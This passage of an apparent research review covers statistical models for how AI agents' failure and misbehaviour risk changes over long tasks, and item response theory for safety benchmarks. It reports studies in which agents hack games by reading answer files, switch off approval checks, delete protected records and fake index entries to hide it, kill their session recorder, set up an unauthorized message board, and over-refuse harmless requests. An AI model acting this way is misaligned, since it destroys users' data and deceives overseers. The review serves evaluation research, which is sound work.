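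Repeated runs provide the missing information, which is how likely an agent that succeeds once on a task is to succeed on it again. The second run usually matches the first when tasks differ a lot in difficulty, but the first result doesn't help predict the second when all the tasks are equally difficult.

In the model, the chance of succeeding twice on one task is p², which is

exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

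The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for each task, so it also holds for the average:

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a chart with a doubling scale for time, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks. With a constant hazard, the shift is exactly one doubling. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds on both runs for 43% of the easy four-hour tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones. The average is 22%, the same as its single-run success rate at eight hours, confirming the one-doubling shift.

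Other explanations can produce the same single-run curve, with 36% success at four hours, but they predict different results for two runs.

| Explanation of the same single-run curve | Both runs succeed at 4 hours | Length at which one run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks alike, falling hazard | 13% | 13 hours |
| Two groups, constant hazards | 22% | 8 hours |
| More varied tasks, rising hazard (k = 2) | 29% | 5.7 hours |
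| The agent always or never succeeds on each task | 36% | 4 hours |

If the agent becomes more likely to fail as each task goes on, the overall curve can flatten only if tasks differ even more than in the two-group example. Those larger differences offset the rising hazard and make runs of the same task agree more.

Zhao also proves a version that doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the sideways shift is at least one doubling at every length. A shift of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against a hazard that only falls or stays constant, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises everywhere.

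### METR's repeated runs

When METR runs an agent on the same task several times, the results agree more often than they would if each run were independent and had the success rate METR's fitted curve predicts. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that under those assumptions, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of these sets, but they do so in 83%.

Zhao estimated 1/k from two METR releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one isn't an independent replication. To show a falling hazard, a model's 95% interval for 1/k would have to lie entirely above 1, and none did in any of the main analyses. The table shows how many of the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) had intervals entirely below 1.

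| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with timed human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate from different batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. This means GPT-5 succeeded twice on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeded once on 74-minute tasks. If hazards were constant, it would succeed twice on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeded once on two-hour tasks.

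An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. The task length at which agents had a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon for a single attempt, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The analysis applies a different method to the same METR data, so it adds no new evidence.

These results depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent once we account for the task's difficulty. If a faulty server spoils every run launched one morning, those runs have similar outcomes for a reason unrelated to the task, and 1/k comes out too low. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, counting a new batch whenever at least an hour passed between launches. Zhao's test found no clear sign of such shared problems,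 but it would detect a modest correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

Another assumption is that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The choice of which tasks to repeat also affects the estimate. In one of Zhao's calculations, harder long tasks were more likely to get repeat runs, and an analyst would estimate 1.14 when the true value was 1. In another, with the opposite pattern, the estimate was 1.73.

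Random error in the human times also pushes the estimate up, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create one. But this can't fully explain the results in the newer release, because the evidence for a rising hazard weakens when only timed tasks are included. Zhao doesn't know why it weakens, though a different mix of tasks is one possible reason.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. Without it, we can't use k to infer what happens during a task. A value above 1 could mean that agents' errors compound as they work, or that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so no analysis of its data can distinguish between these explanations.

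The evidence against Ord's second conclusion is therefore stronger than the evidence for its opposite. Neither METR's curves nor the repeated runs show that hazards fall. It is plausible that hazards rise for the leading models of the older release, but only if all of these assumptions hold.

### From failure to misbehavior

The same mathematics applies to misbehavior, with "clean run" in place of "successful run", but none of the estimates of k carry over. Tasks may well differ more in their risk of misbehavior than in their risk of failure, since an agent can't exploit a grader that has no weakness.

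In a hypothetical set of tasks, one in ten has a badly protected grader. The agent has a 2% chance of cheating at each step on those tasks and never cheats on the rest. An analyst measures the cheating rate on 10-step runs and uses the baseline formula to predict the rate on longer runs.

| Steps | Actual misbehavior per run | Baseline prediction from the 10-step rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
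| 100 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 84% |

The agent's propensity to cheat is constant, and it has cheated on almost every task where it could. The analyst would wrongly conclude that it becomes more careful on long tasks.

Mixing tasks with constant hazards can make the combined hazard appear to fall, but never to rise. So if misbehavior increases faster than the baseline, and the mixture of tasks is the same at every length, a mixture of constant hazards can't explain the increase. Either the agent's tendency to misbehave has risen, or the longer tasks offer more or better opportunities to misbehave per step. A curve that stays below the baseline is much less informative, because mixing alone could produce it.

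Measured misbehavior rates can vary greatly between types of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs by a Claude Sonnet model on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They recorded violations in 100% of the runs on research and communication tasks, 80% on data handling, 4% on system administration and 3% on debugging. These rates partly reflect the labeling method, because the classifier relied mainly on which tools and files the agent used and couldn't check whether an email had left out the private details. But pooling the four categories distorted their model. It estimated a 46% chance of a violation within five steps from a "mild" risk state and 30% from a "critical" one, because mild states were disproportionately common in research and communication tasks, while critical ones were spread across all four categories. Within each category, the chance of a violation rose with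 the risk level.

An incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation set up an unauthorized message board, shows an even larger difference. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) compared the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved with the 700 that some model had. Agents discussed an unsolved task on the board 47 times as often as a solved one. The ratio compares tasks rather than steps, and it can't show whether agents turned to the board because a task was impossible or just because they spent longer on it.

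Running each task more than once would help show whether cheating is concentrated in certain tasks, as it does for success. In the example with the badly protected graders, the agent cheats in 8.7% of 100-step runs. If every task carried the same risk, the agent would cheat in both of two runs on 0.75% of tasks. Because the cheating is concentrated in a tenth of the tasks, it cheats in both runs on 7.5% of all tasks, ten times as many.

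When an agent repeats the same job, the chance that it misbehaves at least once depends on whether the risk is spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on tasks where a safety rule, such as asking before deleting emails, appeared only far back in a long conversation. It completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. If every task carried that same risk, the chance of at least one violation in ten runs of a randomly chosen task would be 73%. If GPT-5.5 always broke the rule on some tasks and never on others, the chance would still be 12.4%.

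METR's data on task success record only whether an agent finished, but a log can show the step at which an agent first misbehaved, for example by deleting a file or editing a test. Researchers can then take all the runs with no misbehavior up to step 100 and count how many misbehave at step 101, without assuming that a short task is like the start of a long one. Bouke cites two studies that did this for tens of thousands of runs, using an agent's first premature claim of a delayed reward as the event.

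Even with logs, mixing tasks distorts comparisons between early and late steps, because the runs that have not misbehaved by step 100 come disproportionately from tasks with little to exploit. Researchers therefore have to compare steps within the same task, which requires many runs of each task. They also have to account separately for runs that stop early, treating stopping as a competing risk.

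The records need more detail as well. Bouke splits the hazard at step t in two:

e_t = a_t × b_t

Here e_t is the chance that the agent causes an unauthorized effect, a_t is the chance that it attempts one, and b_t is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In a study that Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. If e_t falls over a run, the agent may have become more cautious, or it may have run out of unauthorized actions that the environment allows.

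Few published evaluations record enough to estimate these quantities, and none of the 102 that Bouke audited reports everything the full model needs. Only 26 release any step-by-step records, only 11 clearly distinguish a blocked attempt from a successful one, and 79 count an agent that ran out of budget the same as one that failed. Bouke also found 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, so hazards from different evaluations usually can't be compared.

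To test this, researchers could build versions of the same task at several lengths, with each longer version continuing the shorter one, and run every version many times in separate batches. They would record each opportunity to misbehave, each attempt, whether the attempt succeeded, and how the run ended. This would take many runs, but not an impossible number. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, and researchers run 100 tasks ten times each. About two tasks will show misbehavior more than once if the risk is the same for every task, compared with about six if the risk is concentrated in ten tasks. That takes 1,000 runs at a single length, roughly the size of one full METR evaluation, and the researchers would have to repeat it at every length they wanted to compare.

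## How events early in a run change what comes later

Events early in a run could make an agent more likely to misbehave at later steps. The agent's mistakes stay in its context, the text the model reads before each step. It may also have cheated once and got away with it, hit an error it can't fix, or filled up the disk. A long task leaves more time for all of these to happen. The baseline for risk over many steps doesn't account for them, because it assumes the agent is as likely to misbehave at step 500 as at step 1.

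### Mistakes that stay in the context

Agents are more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labeled step by step, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. One mistake may cause the next, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder than others, because agents would make mistakes throughout the hard ones. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to insert mistakes into runs deliberately.

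Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

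A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of a long context by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

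The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as more errors were injected into it. The researchers think this happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

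Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns helped.

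Two things probably explain the reasoning models' immunity. Their training rewards right answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent repairing a program has to keep track of what it has already tried, so it can't ignore its earlier steps as easily. The immunity may therefore be weaker in real work than in running sums.

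*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to measuring misbehavior than a test of wrong sums does. Its agents manage log files and have to leave locked ones in place. Small Qwen models without reasoning broke this rule increasingly often as the episode went on, while the same models with reasoning rarely broke it at any point. On files whose lock status had not changed since the start, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 12.8% of its attempts without reasoning and at most 0.4% with it. The pattern held when the researchers counted every available file as an opportunity instead of counting attempts. This is a rare measurement of rule-breaking that rises within a run. But the researchers only observed the agents and did not edit their histories, so the rise could come from the longer context, the locks that changed along the way or the earlier violations.

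### After the first hack

To study repeated cheating, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) built games with planted ways to cheat that a program can detect. One game was Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The agent could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Opening that file counted as a hack.

In each run, the agent played ten games in a row and remembered all of them. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 20 runs each. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setup. The first hack often came only after several games. Roth and colleagues write that once a model has hacked, it "almost certainly hacks again", and they call hacking addictive.

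Repeated hacking alone doesn't show that the first hack made later ones more likely. Suppose the agent hacks in 80% of its games from the beginning in half the runs, and never hacks in the other half. The overall rate is 40% and the rate after a hack is 80%, although the agent's behavior didn't change during any run. Runs of one model on one game could differ like this by chance, for instance if the agent looks through the files at the start of some runs and not others.

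The timing of the hacks counts against this explanation, though. If some runs were prone to hacking from the start, with a 90% chance of a hack in every game, only one in a thousand of them would get through the first three games without one. When an agent plays honestly for several games and then hacks in almost every game, it must have become more likely to hack during the run.

The only change may be in what the agent knows. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer file was to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it, even among a few other files in the same folder. An agent that has found the file once knows where it is for the rest of the run. In one run, Gemini noted that a file from the previous game had worked and set out to try the same approach in the new one.

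On this reading, the first hack gives the agent a new opportunity but doesn't change its propensity to hack. The word "addictive" suggests that the propensity itself increases. Moving the file after the first hack would be one way to test this. If the agent then searches for the file more eagerly than an agent that has never hacked, its propensity has changed too. The first hack is also the most ambiguous, since the instructions didn't forbid reading other files and an agent may open one out of curiosity. Repeatedly using the answer in later games is harder to excuse.

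A second approach would be to rewrite the agent's history, as Sinha and colleagues did, putting a violation in one copy of a run and an honest step at the same point in another. Tests of prefilling have found that some models can recognize planted text, so the rewriting would have to be convincing. The honest step also isn't a neutral comparison, because correct behavior can make a run riskier. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that a correct decision on one item makes an agent more likely to commit a violation on a similar item later in the session. For instance, an agent that has properly shared one document might then share a confidential one that looks much like it.

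### Obstacles and pressure to finish

Agents may also cheat because solving the task honestly has become difficult. Roth and colleagues tested this by making three of their games harder in five stages while keeping the same two ways to cheat. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose at every stage.

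This is one of the few experiments that changes a task's difficulty and almost nothing else. The Tower of Hanoi cleanly varies the minimum number of moves, from 7 with three disks to 127 with seven. But a longer game also gives the agent more chances to look around, so a higher rate of hacking per run doesn't prove that the agent is more inclined to hack. Wordle is more informative because its harder versions are shorter, so extra steps can't explain a rise in hacking when the agent has two guesses instead of six. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough.

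In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) wrote three office tasks that an agent can't complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent has to bring a store of records under its size limit, but deleting everything it may delete still leaves the store too large, because the remaining records are under a legal hold. In another, completing the task would mean releasing software without the required approval. In the third, it would mean sending a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the company may not share. The right response in each case is to stop and report the problem.

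The experiment varied how hard the software pushed the agent to finish. In the persistence condition, the agent was instructed not to stop until the task was fully done, and whenever it tried to stop early, the software prompted it to continue, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% (56 of 192) to 58.3% (112 of 192).

| Runs with a violation | Without added persistence | With added persistence |
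|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27.1% |

Some agents switched off the approval check and released the software. Others deleted the protected records, then added index entries with made-up values so the records would appear to be there.

Part of the increase could come from longer runs. On a separate set of optimization problems, the three open-weight models (all but Luna) made 12.8 tool calls per run without the persistence instructions and 32.5 with them. If every call carries the same risk, a run 2.5 times as long would raise those models' violation rate from 38.9% to about 71%, close to the 68.8% they actually reached. The call counts come from different tasks, so the match may be luck, but longer runs alone could explain a rise this large. They are a weaker explanation for Luna, which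 had no violations in 48 runs until the researchers added the pressure.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares runs with and without persistence, and in 439 pairs only the persistent run broke a rule. In half of these pairs, the agent broke the rule before receiving any reminder, so the reminders can't have caused the violation by prolonging the run. In those cases the instruction at the start was enough, though it may also have made agents work longer before they first tried to stop. Telling the agent to continue seems to matter more than giving it an extra turn. When the software resumed the run with a line that didn't tell the agent to continue, violations were not significantly different from those without persistence in 23 of 24 comparisons.

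Events during a run can also make it safer. Lee and colleagues added a scripted user who spoke each time the agent finished a step of its plan. When the user told the agent to carry on and said they trusted it, the open-weight models committed violations in 65.3% of runs. When the user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, the rate was 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without added persistence.

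*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents two tools that can both finish the job, one permitted and one forbidden because it would cause harm. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the system tells the agent that the fault isn't in its request. A series of twelve increasingly forceful messages then urges the agent to finish. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has resisted all the pressure. The benchmark has 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, lost resources and threats to the agent's own survival.

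Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score, 79.0%. The scores rose as the pressure increased. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the forbidden tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the description and the warnings were the same.

By the tenth pressure message, the agent has also been working longer and has probably seen the permitted tool fail more often, so the effect of pressure is mixed with the effect of time. If agents had the same 10% chance of first using the forbidden tool at each of twelve stages, 72% would have used it by the end, even if the later messages were no more persuasive than the first. To separate the two effects, researchers could expose some agents to the same errors for the same number of turns without the messages.

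Threats don't always make models misbehave more. When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, hacking rates barely changed, and Claude and Gemini hacked less. An agent could still win those games honestly, whereas the permitted tool in *PropensityBench* never works. Pressure may matter mostly when an agent can't succeed honestly, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

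The persistence study and *PropensityBench* show that pressure can raise misbehavior on a task whose requirements stay the same. Neither varies the length of the task or measures the effect of an obstacle by itself, because the agent faces one in every condition. To conclude from these results that longer tasks are more dangerous, we would need to know how often agents on long tasks meet an obstacle they can't get past honestly, and how much pressure their instructions put on them to finish.

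### Running out of space

Some obstacles come from the length of the run. Disk space shrinks as an agent downloads and builds things, and its context fills with the record of its work. In the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, many of the 65 unsafe and mostly irreversible actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. One agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and the grader still scored the task as solved.

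The audit judged all 65 actions unnecessary for the task, and in 97% of them the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). A search for suspicious commands would have missed 77% of the actions. The human labels had marked 54% as correct, because those labels record whether a step helps the task.

A report of "many" unsafe actions late in runs doesn't show that the risk rises as a run goes on. If most steps in the collection come from long runs, many unsafe actions will too. Showing a rise would require comparing the rate per step in the early and late parts of the same runs, and 65 actions are few for that comparison. The count also depends on the judge. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them.

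Low disk space and a full context may need different remedies. Deleting files frees disk space but not context, so the two problems may just tend to occur together. A full disk gives the agent a reason to delete something, while a full context can make it lose track of what it mustn't delete, for instance when the scaffold's summary leaves out the constraints. More disk space would reduce the need to delete files, and repeating the rules in every summary would help the agent keep track of them.

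### A regression for each step

All these effects can go into one statistical model, a logistic regression in which each row of data is one step of one run:

log( h / (1 − h) ) = α + β_S × log₂ t + β_V × V + β_O × O

Here h is the chance of a violation at step t. Unlike the hazard of a first violation, h also covers steps after a violation has happened. V is 1 if the run already contains a violation and 0 otherwise. O is 1 if the agent faces an obstacle at that step, such as a command that keeps failing or a full disk, and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the risk at step 1 of a run with no violation and no obstacle.

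Each coefficient acts on the odds, h / (1 − h). Doubling the step number multiplies the odds by e^β_S, an earlier violation multiplies them by e^β_V, and an obstacle by e^β_O. With the invented values α = −6.91, β_S = 0.1, β_V = 1.5 and β_O = 0.7, the model gives these risks:

| Step | Earlier violation | Obstacle | Chance of a violation at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 0.10% |
| 128 | No | No | 0.20% |
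| 128 | No | Yes | 0.40% |
| 128 | Yes | No | 0.90% |
| 128 | Yes | Yes | 1.8% |

β_S measures the effect of the step number among runs with the same values of V and O. It could be zero even if long runs become more dangerous as they go on, because they might do so entirely by accumulating violations and obstacles. A user who only wants to know how risk changes over a run should therefore leave V and O out of the model. A researcher who wants to know why it changes should put them in.

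A positive β_V would mean that violations tend to follow violations, but we would also see this pattern if some tasks offered more to exploit. In the earlier example, where only one task in ten has a badly protected grader, a run with a violation in its first ten steps has about 12 times the odds of another at step 11 as a run with none so far, even though the first violation had no effect on later ones. Researchers could remove this error by running each task many times and giving each task its own constant in place of the single α. Differences between runs of the same task would remain, and only an experiment that assigns the histories at random would deal with those.

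If self-conditioning applies to violations as it does to sums, V should count only the violations still in the agent's context. If the Wordle hacks repeat because the agent has already located the file, the statistical model needs a separate variable for whether the agent has located it. Otherwise, β_V will include that effect.

β_O is open to a similar error, because agents create some of their own obstacles. A careless agent breaks more things and may also break more rules, without the one causing the other. Researchers can avoid this by inserting obstacles at random, such as a tool that fails in half of the runs. They could also add a term for the combination of an obstacle and an instruction to keep going. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, Luna committed no violations until it had both, although the standard software already included some encouragement to finish.

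Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a simpler model of this kind to 84,540 runs by eight language models. The task imitates a famous psychology experiment with children and marshmallows. At each of 20 steps, the agent either takes one marshmallow, which ends the run, or waits for a chance at two. The model is

log( h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t)) ) = α_t + X_i β

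where h_i(t) is the chance that agent i takes the marshmallow at step t if it has waited until then. X_i describes the experimental conditions and the language model, and β holds their coefficients. Every step has its own constant α_t, so the risk can rise and fall in any pattern. An agent that gives in at step 3 contributes three rows, marked 0, 0 and 1, and an agent that never gives in contributes twenty zeros.

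About one agent in six took the marshmallow early. At any step, the odds of taking it early were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. If the adult's risk at some step were 0.5%, the child's would be 4.2%. Making agents question themselves before each choice raised the odds by 10%, and showing them other agents' choices made almost no difference.

Averaged over all the models, the risk was highest at the first step, where 6.2% gave in, and low afterward. But Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second period of high risk late in the run that doesn't show in the average. Agents using these two models weren't safe just because they had got through the first few steps.

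Taking the marshmallow isn't misbehavior, since the rules allow it. The design also can't measure repetition. Because a run ends at the first event, V would be 0 in every row and β_V would be impossible to estimate. *PropensityBench* has the same limit. A study of misbehavior would have to let agents continue after a violation, in a sandbox where they can't do real damage. It could also block the honest route at step 20 in half the runs and at step 200 in the other half, on a task that most runs take more than 200 steps to finish. If agents broke more rules just after the later block, something in the extra 180 steps would have changed how they respond to the same obstacle.

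## Latent-trait models of ability, difficulty and safety

Giving each task its own constant in the step-by-step regression separates the task's own risk from the risk due to earlier events in the run. Item response theory (IRT) also gives each agent a constant. Statisticians and psychologists developed it for exams, where a student's mark depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Applied to misbehavior, it could separate how safe an agent is from how tempting its tasks were.

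The agent's constant is a latent trait, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from a pattern of responses to items. An item can be an exam question, a prompt, or a situation in which an agent could misbehave.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Georg Rasch published the simplest IRT model in 1960. Applied to safe behavior, it is

log( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b

Here P is the chance that the agent behaves safely on the item, θ is the agent's level of the trait, and b is the item's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to behave safely on it. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of safe behavior by e (about 2.7) on every item.

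This example uses three hypothetical agents and three situations. In the first situation, a rule forbids changing a settings file, and the agent can easily do the job without changing it (b = −2). In the second, the tests are failing and the agent could edit them (b = 0). In the third, the agent can't finish without an approval that nobody has given (b = 1).

| Chance of safe behavior | Settings file | Failing tests | Missing approval |
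|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (θ = −1) | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| Agent B (θ = 0) | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| Agent C (θ = 2) | 98% | 88% | 73% |

In the Rasch model, every agent finds the same items hardest, and every item ranks the agents in the same order. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, relaxes this by giving each item a discrimination, a:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a × (θ − b)

Discrimination is how sharply the chance of safe behavior changes around the item's difficulty. If the missing approval had a discrimination of 3, Agent B would behave safely 5% of the time and Agent C 95%, so this item would separate the two agents very well. With a discrimination of 0.3, the chances would be 43% and 57%. Agent A would then have a 35% chance, better than its 27% on the failing tests, while Agent C would still do worse on the approval than on the tests. In the 2PL, which of two items is harder can depend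 on the agent. (METR's curve for task success has almost the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of b.)

Researchers have to estimate θ, b and a from a table of responses. Suppose they already know the three difficulties, and a new agent behaves safely on the settings file and the failing tests but not on the missing approval. Under the Rasch model, the probability of that pattern is 17% if θ is −1, 32% if θ is 0, and 23% if θ is 2. It peaks at 36% when θ is 0.64, the maximum likelihood estimate. Three responses don't narrow θ down much.

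θ has no finite estimate for an agent that behaves safely on every item, because a higher θ always makes that record more probable. Analysts usually deal with this by assuming in advance that extreme values of θ are unlikely, so the estimates for agents that rarely misbehave depend heavily on that assumption.

### Why agents and items share a scale

An item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which an agent has an even chance of behaving safely. The predicted chance of safe behavior depends only on the difference between the agent's trait level, θ, and b, so both have to be on the same scale.

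This lets evaluators compare agents that faced different items. Agent B behaves safely 88% of the time when tested only on items like the settings file, and 27% of the time when tested only on items like the missing approval. An estimate that accounts for item difficulty should put θ near 0 in both cases, even though the raw rates would suggest two very different agents.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every θ and every b doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. The scale has no natural unit either, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts often set the average agent at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. An agent at 2 is then two standard deviations above the study's average. It isn't twice as safe as an agent at 1, and it would get a lower number in a study of safer agents. To compare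 results from two studies, researchers need some items or agents that appear in both.

### Three assumptions

Both models assume that a single trait accounts for an agent's responses. Describing an agent that never touches a forbidden file but often exaggerates what it has accomplished takes at least two numbers. A single θ would mix the two tendencies in proportions that depend on how many items of each kind the test contained.

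They also assume local independence, which means that once we know θ and the items' parameters, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another. Exams break this assumption when several questions refer to the same passage, and agent runs can break it much more severely. In the Wordle experiment, agents that had found the answer file once nearly always used it again. If each of the ten games counted as a separate item, a single discovery could look like many independent signs of a low θ. Treating the whole run as one item would avoid this but discard the information about when the agent first cheated.

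The remaining assumption is that the response is monotonic, meaning that a higher θ never lowers the chance of the safe response. This is reasonable if θ represents a tendency to follow rules, but it can fail if θ represents ability, because a more able agent gets further into a task and may find more ways to cheat.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether a single trait explains how language models do on safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, and kept 5,067 items after removing those that were unscorable or that every model answered alike. Each item was a single prompt, and each model answered it once.

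The researchers used the 2PL because discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, which the Rasch model doesn't allow. But the 2PL adds a parameter for every item, and 192 models is a small sample by the standards of human testing. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination keeps growing as the software improves the fit. When they fitted two halves of the models separately, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that make extreme values unlikely raised this to 76%.

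The researchers fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight scores. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, looking for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the correlations between those scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69%, and three 77%.

| Benchmark | Rewarded response | Scoring method | Factor |
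|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
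| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm in context | String matching | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with this measure of truthfulness (0.01), but its correlation with contextual harm was 0.65.

The evidence for a third dimension is weaker than for a second. When the researchers fitted all the items together instead of one benchmark at a time, one statistical criterion favored two dimensions. Another kept improving up to four dimensions, but the gains were much smaller after the second. The researchers conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that they can't cleanly distinguish between two and three with their data.

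The factor names also need caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as "not necessarily validated constructs", only summaries of which benchmarks group together. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness, while AdvBench falls under contextual harm with Health-ORSC. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks that use string matching, which checks an answer for particular phrases, so part of what they share may be the scoring method.

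Even a single benchmark may measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested HarmBench for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another at the same level of the trait. It found items on which models from different developers scored differently despite the same overall tendency to refuse. For instance, if a company trains its model especially hard against one kind of harmful request, the model's score on items of that kind will exaggerate its general tendency to refuse.

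### The case against a single safety score

OR-Bench-Hard loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but with the opposite sign. Models that did well on either of the other two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This is likely because training a model more strongly to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes.

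A model that refused every request would score 100% on the five benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across the six. A model that gave the right response 80% of the time on each benchmark would average 80%. The model that refused everything would rank higher despite being useless, because five of the six benchmarks reward refusal and only one penalizes it.

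Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scoring, so that refusals increase the score as they do on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, raises the average correlation among the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score becomes a coherent measure of strictness, but not of safety, because a model at the top of the scale refuses harmless requests and one at the bottom helps with harmful ones.

A single safety score is therefore open to two objections. Models differ along more than one dimension, so two models with the same score can have different weaknesses. Also, the best position on the refusal dimension is somewhere in the middle, and a score can't represent this if higher always means better.

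The factors also depend on which benchmarks the researchers included. Six of the eight measure whether models refuse too little or too much, and none gives a model tools or a multi-step task. The analysis couldn't have found a factor for editing tests, deleting files or overselling finished work, because nothing in the data measured them. It shows that one trait isn't enough to describe even answers to single prompts, but not how many traits are needed to describe agents' behavior.

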